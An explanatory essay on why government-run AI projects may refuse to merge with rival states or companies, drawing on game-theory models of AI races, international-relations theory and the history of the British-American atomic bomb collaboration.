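# Why nationalised AI projects resist joining forces with rival states and companies

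## What a nationalised AI project is, and what joining forces would mean

A nationalised AI project is an effort to build advanced artificial intelligence in which a government owns the project, or directs it closely enough to decide what the developers build and who can use it. Governments have run large technical programmes this way before, including those that built the atomic bomb and landed people on the Moon. In 2024 an American advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

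A common worry about nationalised AI projects is that a government would refuse to join its project to a rival's, even if joining made the work safer or cheaper. The usual explanations are security and the prestige of achieving something few can. Those who hold this view expect private AI companies to make deals more readily. Whether any of this is true depends a good deal on what "nationalised" and "joining forces" mean, since both terms can describe many different arrangements.

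### How much control makes a project national

Ownership is not a very good test of whether an AI project is nationalised. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalisation as a continuum and looks at four powers: custody of the model, authority to release it, control over access, and the final say in disagreements. Custody mostly means control of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

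A government can hold several of these powers without owning any shares. Hastings-Woodhouse describes one legal route in the United States, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. A president who used it to claim most of the country's AI computing hardware could prevent anyone outside the government's project from training a leading model, though the companies would still exist and have shareholders. Whether the Act allows this without the agreement of Congress or the courts is disputed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three forms of national project: the state takes over existing developers, builds a separate project of its own, or enters a public-private partnership, which a government and companies fund and run together without full state ownership.

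Each degree of control had at least one example in late 2026. Under the loosest, a government sets terms and leaves the companies to run themselves. In September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Binding regulation would go further, but the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

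Contracts give a government more control, because a customer can demand things that a regulator cannot. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had put Claude into classified government systems but excluded its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. In February 2026 it threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms of service, then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, as the blogger jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The government could therefore punish the company for refusing, though that is still some way short of running it.

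A state can also take a minority stake in a company. State-backed institutions joined a funding round of nearly $16 billion for DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Such a stake need not give the state control. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) described fundraising that left the founder, Liang Wenfeng, more firmly in charge. By the autumn, the United States had only talked about taking stakes. When asked about doing so in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might. Maybe I could do that", as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

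The newest public-private partnership is the European Future AI Lab, which the French presidency announced on 2 December 2026 (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Its backers plan to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, so when it was announced it had an agreement and funding but had not trained any models.

The clearest case of outright state ownership is in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute is the applied research arm of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council, and in October 2026 it released three models, including one named "Falcon Emirati", according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).

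The Abu Dhabi institute clearly meets the definition of a nationalised project, and the accord clearly does not. Whether the cases in between meet it depends on who decides what the developers build, which can change even if the company's ownership stays the same.

### Where things stood in December 2026

In both the United States and China, private companies build the frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. According to the Cairo Review's mid-2026 analysis, neither government was close to formal seizure, but both were moving closer to their developers by different routes.

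The US government started from a weak position and has been adding powers under pressure. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary process for companies to give the government 30 days' access to a model before release. Separately that month, the government directed Anthropic to temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a model the company had judged ready for the public, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. The government thereby exercised release authority, one of the four powers, without any ownership. Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service.

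Beijing has long had strong means of shaping what a private company does: model registration, data rules, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how far state money now reaches into the technology sector. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and gives a reason to expect it to stop short of seizure: a nationalised lab could lose its best engineers and slow down, which would defeat the purpose. It also found no evidence that Chinese AI labs were deeply involved in the country's military industry. On that one measure, the American companies had closer ties to their government than the Chinese labs did.

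No state-owned AI project was near the frontier in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi institute's October models centred on Arabic, which is useful but is a different goal from reaching the frontier. Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, has aimed higher. In September it released K2 Horizon, a family of models that *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) reported on as the largest of their kind. "Fully open" describes how much the developers publish, not how capable the models are. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points* (2026), the biggest version scored 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model capability, 30 points above its predecessor. The accompanying commentary was right to describe a lab closing a gap, though the gap had not yet closed.

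Saudi Arabia instead turned to MiniMax, a Chinese company, for an Arabic model while it pursued large technology partnerships with American firms, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026). Saudi Arabia is behind in AI and not competing to lead, and it seems to have had little trouble working with companies from both countries.

No government owned a leading AI developer outright in December 2026, so nobody has seen a government decide whether to merge such a project with a rival's. The evidence has to come from older state programmes in other technologies, from governments' dealings with each other over privately built AI, and from the companies' own record.

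### Five degrees of joining forces

"Joining forces" can mean anything from a phone call to a shared laboratory, so it helps to rank the forms of cooperation by how much each side hands over.

1. Sharing incident reports. Each side tells the other when a model has done something dangerous or when somebody has misused one. This gives away embarrassing facts but little technology. The Cairo Review puts incident reporting and crisis communication on its short list of subjects that the United States and China could realistically discuss.

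2. Testing each other's models. Outside experts probe a model for dangerous abilities, before release if possible. The weights can stay at home, but the testers learn what the model can do and where its safeguards fail, and a hostile tester could use both. Several American companies already accept voluntary tests by their own government. Doing the same for a foreign one is a bigger step.

3. Sharing computing power. One party lets another train or run models on its machines, or several build a cluster together. The European lab is an example. Seven countries are supplying public computing time alongside €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

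4. Pooling a programme under separate controls. The parties split the work and the bill, but each keeps charge of its own part and could in principle take it home. The International Space Station runs roughly on these lines, with each partner responsible for the modules it supplied. The F-35 fighter is a more lopsided version: allied governments pay into an American-led programme and receive technology, subcontracts and places in the queue according to how much they put in.

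5. One project under joint control. The parties share staff, computing power and weights, and neither can act alone. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model.

A merger, in which two projects become one, is the strongest form of joining forces. The two sides normally share control, but a stronger project can also absorb a weaker one and stay in charge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a successful national project would probably absorb friendly projects in this way and block hostile ones. A government that announces it has "joined forces" with another project may therefore also be trying to shut out rivals.

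Joint control could rest on hardware as well as trust. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a cryptographic scheme in which the chips for a large training run start work only after every party has approved the job, so any partner could veto it. The chips would need new security features, which take years to design and build in.

### Why anyone wants projects to merge

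The safety argument for joining forces is that it reduces the pressure to race. When two projects each fear the other will get there first, both have a reason to test less, because a month spent testing lets the other gain ground. If they become one project, testing no longer puts either behind the other. The argument is weaker if other rivals stay outside the merger. Two allies that merge may well go on racing a third country, perhaps faster than before because they have pooled their resources.

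Cost is another reason to join forces. Belfield put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million, spreading the price of the hardware over its useful life, and projected that this would reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend held. The computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the run. By 2030, on his figures, the largest cluster could draw 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people. Countries set up CERN for a similar reason. Particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so countries shared the cost.

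The cost argument for joining forces is strongest for the middle powers, countries with real technical and economic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. It is weakest for the United States and China, even though merging their projects would do most to end the race. Belfield thinks the biggest technology companies could just about afford a cluster costing hundreds of billions, though each would be "betting the company".

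The last argument is that shared control would prevent a single government or company from reaching AGI alone, since it might then use AGI against everybody else. Rivals who saw this coming might also threaten or attack a solo project before it finished. Belfield includes legitimacy in this argument, meaning that people could accept a shared project as fair and expect some of the benefits.

He ranks three kinds of Western project (private, national, and a partnership of the United States with its allies) on seven properties. The allied partnership ranks first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. The national project ranks first on security and last on avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. These rankings are his own judgements, and they mean that the arrangement he likes best is the one he thinks least likely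 to happen. He calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", because AI has military uses that particle physics lacks and because the risk of espionage is so high.

### Three claims in one

The claim that nationalised AI projects resist joining forces with rivals combines three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

The first claim is that state projects join forces with rivals less than companies do. A fair test has to compare how each responds to the same degree of joining. A company that shares incident reports with a competitor has not shown itself more cooperative than a government that refuses a merger, because the government was asked for far more.

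The second is that security and prestige are the reasons. The most useful evidence is what officials said to each other at the time, especially in private, and whether they refused even when there was little to steal or little prestige to lose. A government might also turn down a deal for other reasons, such as cost or doubt that the other side would keep its word.

The third claim, that state ownership and not just rivalry makes projects resist merging, is the hardest to test because governments tend to take over a technology when a rival is close behind or already ahead. The American commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI wanted it for "racing to and acquiring" the technology. A project started for that reason would probably resist merging with its rival whoever owned it. Separating the two causes requires cases where only one is present, such as AI projects run jointly by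 friendly governments, which involve states but little rivalry, and competing AI companies, which are rivals but privately owned. If the friendly governments merge their projects easily and the companies do not, rivalry is the better explanation.

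## Why a government would refuse to merge its AI project

People who expect governments to keep their AI projects apart usually give four reasons: security, fear of what a partner would gain, promises that nobody can enforce, and prestige. Officials may cite several at once, but each would lead a government to behave differently. A government worried about leaks should be fairly happy to join a partner with excellent security, while one worried about prestige should care more about who gets the credit.

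### Security

A thief can steal model weights by copying a file, and the owner may not notice. Everyone who can reach the file is therefore a security risk, and a merger usually adds people and sites. Suppose each site that holds the weights has a 2% chance of a theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is just under 10% with five sites and about 33% with twenty. A partner with poor security can undo everybody else's precautions, and a government has much less power to vet and punish a partner's staff than its own.

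The thief still needs computing hardware to run the model, and a stolen copy goes out of date as the owner trains a better one. But if the project is close to AGI, a rival may need only a few months with a stolen model.

A merger can also reduce the number of targets, if the two projects move into one well-guarded building and close their other sites. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who think espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived. If those analysts are right, a government that refuses a merger gives up the safety benefits to protect secrets its rival may soon have anyway.

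The security argument against merging is strongest when the proposed partner is an ally and the government fears theft by someone else. If the partner is the main rival, the merger itself gives that rival the model weights, so there is little left to leak. A government that cites security in that case is really objecting to its rival having the technology at all.

A government may also fear sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. A government that expects this has a good reason to keep a rival's engineers out of its data centres, since they would learn where to strike. But a rival with a real share in the project would have less reason to sabotage it, because it would be damaging its own work.

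### What the partner would gain

Even a partner that leaks nothing and keeps every promise can be a problem if it gains more from the deal. Many political scientists in the 1980s thought cheating was the main obstacle to agreements between states. *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) replied that they had missed a more basic problem. Without an authority above states, nobody can punish a state for breaking a deal, but nobody can reliably stop one state from attacking another either. A government therefore has to consider how a deal would change the balance of power, as well as whether the deal would benefit it.

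Suppose a leading country has an AI capability of 10 on some scale and its rival has 6. A joint project would raise them to 13 and 12. Both countries would gain, but the leader's margin would fall from 4 to 1. A government that expects peaceful relations would probably accept. One that thinks its rival might use the extra strength against it could reasonably refuse, even though refusing leaves it with a weaker AI. Besides the fear of losing a war, *L'orizzonte della cooperazione*, an Italian review of the debate, describes a fear of domination, in which a state keeps its territory but loses some of its autonomy.

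The political scientist Duncan Snidal replied that this concern usually weakens as the number of states grows. If the example included eight other countries outside the project, each with a capability of 6, the leader's margin over its partner would still fall from 4 to 1, but its margin over each of the other eight would rise from 4 to 7. Refusing the deal could now also leave the leader relatively worse off, because the partner might make a similar deal with someone else.

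Snidal's argument is still disputed. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) is a debate over it, in which Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist case. *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003) traced Snidal's result to two assumptions that Mosher considers inaccurate.

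The dispute about large numbers of states may not matter much for frontier AI. The United States and China are so far ahead of other countries that their rivalry is close to the two-state case, where Snidal agreed that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation. But there are many middle powers, and each has more to fear from falling behind the two leaders than from another middle power gaining slightly more from a shared project.

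### Promises that nobody can enforce

A merger could fail even if both sides expected equal gains. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that expects to become stronger cannot convincingly promise not to use that strength, so its opponent may prefer to fight before the balance of power shifts.

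The same reasoning applies to an AI merger. At the start, the leading project has methods that its partner lacks, so the partner has good reason to cooperate. The partner's engineers learn more each month, and once they have little left to learn, their government can call them home to work on its own project. The leader cannot take back what they know. If the leader foresees this, it refuses the merger, even though the partner might sincerely intend to stay.

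Companies face a milder version of this problem because they can sue, but states have no comparable remedy. Oye (1985) writes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states "cannot guarantee that they will adhere to their promises", because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher authority. Grieco quotes Charles Lipson's similar remark that in international relations "constraints on opportunism are weak".

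The partners could reduce the risk by sharing in stages, so each has something to lose by leaving early. They could also split the work so neither learns how to do all of it, or use Belfield's scheme for a shared veto over training runs. Each remedy makes the merger less complete, and splitting the work also makes it harder for safety staff to see the whole system.

A partner that expects years of benefits from a merger has less reason to walk out. But Fearon has pointed out that a long future together also makes the opening negotiation harder, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms if those terms will last for decades. Two governments could agree that a merger was a good idea and still spend years arguing about who would run it. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that AGI could help countries make binding commitments, which might eventually ease the problem,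 but that would come too late for a merger whose purpose was to build AGI safely.

### Prestige

Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) compares some expensive state projects to conspicuous consumption, in which people buy things partly because others cannot afford them. Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon make the related argument that some states pay for spectacular achievements to defend their place at the top of an international order. On this view, an achievement brings a country less prestige if a partner pays half the bill, because it no longer shows what the country can do alone.

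Governments seem to connect AI with national standing. More than 60 countries have published national AI strategies, and the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) attributes this partly to a growing belief that AI capacity determines a country's global standing and influence. This is only weak evidence that prestige makes governments refuse partners, because a country can want AI for its standing and still build it with others, as the same article recommends for most countries.

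Leading a joint project can also bring prestige, since other countries have visibly agreed to follow. A government that cares about prestige might welcome a merger as long as it provides the director, the site and the name. Prestige better explains a quarrel over those things than a flat refusal, and it is a poor explanation for turning down cooperation that the public would never hear about.

### A model of enmity in AI races

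A small mathematical model makes the dispute over relative gains easier to follow. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

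In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

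In the simplest version, none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*. That gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if this is above 1.

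When μ = 1, three teams with the maximum enmity have a one-in-three chance of a safe outcome. If two of them merge, the chance rises to one in two. If the remaining two teams also halve their enmity, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and they list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. However, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams can make the race safer, because a highly capable team is more likely to win and has less need to take risks.

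Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is, a close race becomes more dangerous. Rivals that tested each other's models would learn some of this, so even a modest step toward joining forces could increase the pressure to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy also makes trust harder to build.

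### When a merger beats racing

The paper treats mergers as something to encourage but does not work out when a team would agree to one. Its payoffs can help answer that question. The extension here uses invented numbers for illustration and is not one of the paper's results.

Imagine two projects. If they race, the chance of a safe outcome is *s*, and one project has a probability *p* of winning. With probability *p* it gets 1 from a safe race, and otherwise it gets 1 − *e*. Racing is therefore worth

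*s*[1 − (1 − *p*)*e*].

If the projects merge, the chance of a safe outcome is *m*. Let *q* be the probability that the project's own side ends up controlling the merged one. Merging is worth

*m*[1 − (1 − *q*)*e*].

A project should agree to merge if the second value is at least as high as the first. The table gives the lowest value of *m* at which this holds when racing has an 80% chance of ending safely (*s* = 0.8).

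| Project deciding | Enmity (*e*) | Chance of winning the race (*p*) | Chance of controlling the merger (*q*) | Lowest acceptable *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Leader | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Laggard | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Leader, fearing betrayal | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.35 | None |
| Leader, fearing betrayal | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

When enmity is high, the leader will give up its advantage only if merging cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to about 7%, but when enmity is low, almost any improvement is enough. The laggard would accept a merger even if it were less safe than the race, because merging gives it a better chance of control. A laggard's enthusiasm for merging is therefore not good evidence that it cares about safety. This fits Britain's behaviour in 1941–42, when it became keener to join the American atomic bomb project as its own fell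 behind.

Fear of betrayal has a much larger effect when enmity is high. At *e* = 0.9, the leader prefers racing to even a perfectly safe merger if it thinks its chance of controlling the merged project is below about 46%. At *e* = 0.2 there is no such cut-off, and the leader would give up control completely if that raised the chance of a safe outcome to 92%.

Prestige can also lead a government to refuse. If sharing the credit cuts the value of the merged project's success by a tenth, whoever controls it, then at *e* = 0.2 and even odds of control the leader needs *m* to be at least 0.91 instead of 0.82. At *e* = 0.9 it refuses every merger. A little national pride could therefore stop bitter rivals from making a deal that was only just worthwhile.

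The table keeps the safety of the race fixed, which makes the high-enmity cases look better than they should. In the formula from Armstrong and colleagues, enmity also makes the race more dangerous, so the rivals that most need to merge are also the hardest to persuade. For example, if μ is 1.44, two teams with an enmity of 0.9 have an 80% chance of a safe outcome, but at 0.2 they would take every precaution without merging.

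### What companies can trade

Suppose the merger in this example had a 90% chance of a safe outcome, with even odds of control and an enmity of 0.9. The leader would refuse, because merging is worth 0.495 to it and racing is worth 0.512. Merging would raise the laggard's expected payoff from 0.368 to 0.495. This gain is more than seven times the leader's loss, so a payment from the laggard to the leader could make both better off.

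Companies have ordinary ways of making that payment. A buyer can offer cash for control, or the two sides can divide the shares of the new company unevenly. If the split gives each side the same chance of control as it had in the race, say 60% for the leader and 40% for the laggard, both prefer any merger that is safer than racing. The leader's owners can also sell their whole stake, giving up control for money they can spend on something else.

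Governments can make side payments too, such as market access, military protection, committee seats and subcontracts like those in the F-35 programme. But control of a national AI project has no market price, and a government cannot sell its share and stop governing. Its voters may also object to any payment that looks like buying or selling national security.

Companies' other advantage is that courts can enforce their agreements. A merger contract can set out who appoints the directors, what happens to trade secrets if the deal falls apart, and how much a party pays for pulling out. If a party breaks the contract, a judge can award damages or order it to stop. This makes a higher *q* believable, because the leader does not have to rely on its partner's goodwill.

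This legal protection has limits. Damages would do little to compensate a company whose former partner had used its methods to reach AGI first, and no court can make an engineer forget how to train a model. Competition law may also prevent two leading developers from merging. Courts are most useful to companies in the same country. An American and a Chinese developer would need both governments' permission to merge, and neither could count on the other country's courts if the deal went wrong.

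### Whether states are worse enemies than companies

The usual argument assumes that enmity is higher between states than between companies. Nobody has measured this, but there is a good case for it when the states are military rivals. A state that loses the race might face a rival able to coerce or conquer it, whereas a company that loses may go bankrupt. Investors can also own shares in several competing companies, and companies can invest in their competitors. Google has invested in Anthropic, so a success for Anthropic is not a complete loss for Google.

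Some American leaders talk as if the stakes were total. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states put their survival first. Together, these imply an enmity close to 1.

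Fearon is more sceptical about the military stakes. In an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If so, the country that came second would keep its nuclear deterrent and have much less to fear from a rival's success. It might even benefit, since countries can adopt medicines and industrial methods that another country's AI discovered.

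The assumption looks even weaker for allies. Canada might worry about becoming dependent on a safe American AGI, but it is unlikely to regard one as anywhere near as bad as a disaster. Some AI companies, however, may have high enmity toward each other. If their leaders believe that whoever builds AGI first will shape the future, they would see losing to a competitor they distrust as much worse than losing customers. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, notes that people justify racing by pointing to DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI as well as to China.

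Enmity therefore seems to depend more on what each side expects the winner to do than on who owns the projects. Nationalisation could still increase it, because if a government takes over a developer for military reasons, other governments have more cause to see that developer's success as a threat. Racing can have the same effect. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it.

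### When cooperation pays

RAND, an American research institute, has published two sets of game-theory models of the AI race between the United States and China. The newer set, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is pessimistic. It begins with a single-round game in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes made the competition worse.

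Root found conditions for cooperation only after he added dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of the technology and AI that does not do what its developers intended. Even then, the cooperation supported non-proliferation (keeping dangerous AI from spreading), which two countries can pursue without sharing a laboratory.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, gave a more exact condition. Each of two countries chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either goes faster, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a probability *x* of finishing first, which is less than half. Speeding up alone pays if

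(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 4 and *x* be 0.3. The extra expected reward from speeding up is then 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If the shared danger lowers each country's expected reward by 1, both speed up and end up with 6 each, instead of the 7 each they would get at the normal pace. If the danger lowers it by 2, neither wants to speed up alone. But if one country expects the other to speed up, it faces the danger either way and might as well speed up too. Both going slowly and both going fast are then stable, and which one happens depends on what each country believes the other will do.

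Abraham and colleagues also considered a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier if AGI is probably far off and the countries earn good returns from careful development in the meantime. The threat of a permanent return to racing can then deter both sides from cheating, provided each can detect it. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there are fewer future rewards to lose. This view of repeated play is more hopeful than Root's, though it suggests that governments should make their agreements early.

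Both RAND studies leave out a lot. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the two countries may face different payoffs and may not know each other's. They also assume that governments direct their companies' choices, which the United States in particular does only partly.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the players think it is. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a race with a mutual pause worth 0. If one side stops, the other does better to stop too when the chance of disaster times its harm is greater than the chance of success times its benefit. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, stopping is better when the risk of disaster is above 10%.

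That break-even point does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because nobody loses to a rival that has also stopped. The harm from losing matters a great deal in a merger, where the rival is part of the project and might take control of it. Two hostile governments could therefore find it easier to agree to stop building dangerous AI than to build it together, although each would still need a way to check that the other had stopped.

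## The atomic bomb: a British-American merger and a rejected plan for all nations

The nearest precedent for a merger of two nationalised AI projects is the 1943 merger of the British and American atomic bomb projects. The two countries were wartime allies, and both feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Even so, they took almost two years to agree on terms, and the United States ended the arrangement about three years later.

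### Britain holds back

In the spring of 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely powerful bomb. A committee of British scientists, code-named Maud, reported in July 1941 that a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943. By September Churchill and his military chiefs had approved the work, which made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Several American centres were also studying uranium, but with less urgency. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, President Roosevelt's chief science advisers, at first wondered whether the research should continue.

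The British findings changed their minds. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, who asked him to draft a letter to the British, according to the US Department of Energy's history on OSTI, its research database. Two days later the president wrote to Churchill proposing that they "correspond or converse" about the Maud committee's subject, as Kimball (2007) recounts in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*. Churchill did not agree until December, and his government showed no enthusiasm for a joint project. Brown argues that this was because the British thought they were ahead in the science and because imperialism blinded them to the economic realities.

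Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, had given him a more careful reason that summer. He thought a country with a uranium enrichment plant could "dictate terms" to everyone else. Even with a neighbour he trusted, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy", so he advised against urging the Americans to do the work. Cherwell did not accuse the Americans of planning to cheat, but he worried that Britain would have no remedy if they did. This is the commitment problem, and it arose here between close allies.

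British officials also doubted that the Americans could keep a secret, although Kimball notes that Stalin had already found out about the British project in September 1941.

### The Americans restrict exchange

By the middle of 1942 Britain had fallen behind the United States. It lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, thought a full-sized plant was out of the question in wartime. On 30 July he warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset". Britain still had something to contribute to a "merger", he wrote, but would soon have little or nothing. Britain was now like the laggard in the earlier worked example.

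Churchill thought he already had a deal, because he and Roosevelt had agreed in June to share information without restriction. But they had not written the agreement down, and Kimball says this allowed the Americans running the project to be unaware of it, or to pretend to be.

Conant argued against sharing with the British in a letter to Bush on 14 December 1942, which Wellerstein (2012) describes in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*. Before the American effort moved from research to construction under the army's control, Conant wanted a clear rule on what the British could see. The next day, Bush's committee repeated much of his reasoning, often word for word, in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which went to the government's most senior officials. The National Security Archive has put the report online.

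Bush and Conant thought the only reason for allies to share military secrets was to help win the war they were fighting. The British had told them that Britain would not build production plants during the war, so American plant designs would not help the British war effort.

They then worked out what the United States would lose if it stopped sharing altogether. British research on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, was useful but not vital. The Americans could also manage without a team in Canada that led the way in experiments with heavy water, which could be used to make plutonium. Canada might retaliate by withholding heavy water from a plant at Trail, British Columbia, but that plant would make only half a ton a month, while the Americans expected their own plants to make two and a half tons a month by January 1944. The effect of losing Canadian uranium ore was harder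 to assess. Overall, the committee saw "no unduly serious hindrance" to the project, though it expected the British to be displeased.

Bush's committee considered ending the exchange of information, sharing everything, or sharing only what the recipient could use immediately. It recommended the third option, with a different rule for each kind of work.

| Work | What the Americans would share |
|---|---|
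| Electromagnetic separation of uranium | Nothing, because the British were not working on it |
| Gaseous diffusion | Everything, between the American firms building the plant and their British counterparts |
| Plutonium and heavy water | Scientific research, but no plant designs |
| Bomb design | Nothing |

The main advantage the committee gave for restricting exchange was that "secrecy could be more easily controlled", but security alone does not explain the rules. The committee agreed that ending all exchange would protect secrets better, yet rejected that option. The Americans were readiest to share where they expected something in return. For example, the committee left exchange open on diffusion, where British knowledge could speed up the American plant.

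They were also thinking about the post-war world. Bush's report predicted that atomic power could "greatly influence the entire world economic relationship". According to Wellerstein, Bush and Conant worried that the British wanted to join for scientific and commercial prestige after the war. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, told the British ambassador that some American officials expected to return to big business and wanted to keep control of the commercial uses. Cherwell made matters worse by telling the Americans that Britain saw the bomb mainly as a way to restrain the Soviet Union after the war. This is good evidence that fear of a partner's gains can obstruct a merger even between allies, though these two worried more about industry and influence than about fighting each other.

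Churchill complained throughout the first half of 1943 that the Americans were withholding information. In February he reminded Hopkins of a promise to put things right, and protested that the War Department wanted news of British experiments while "refusing altogether any information about theirs" (Churchill, 1943, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*). In May he arrived in Washington with studies for an independent British bomb. According to the University of Cambridge's catalogue entry for Churchill's telegram home, Roosevelt agreed to share information on the understanding that the weapon would be available for use in the war. That understanding met Bush's test for sharing. By August the Americans still had not kept the promise.

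### The terms of the Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943, this time putting the terms in writing. They argued in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, that pooling "all available British and American brains and resources" would produce a bomb sooner and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful.

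Britain and the United States agreed never to use the bomb against each other. This required no sacrifice while they were allies, but it would have been the hardest of their promises to enforce if they had become enemies.

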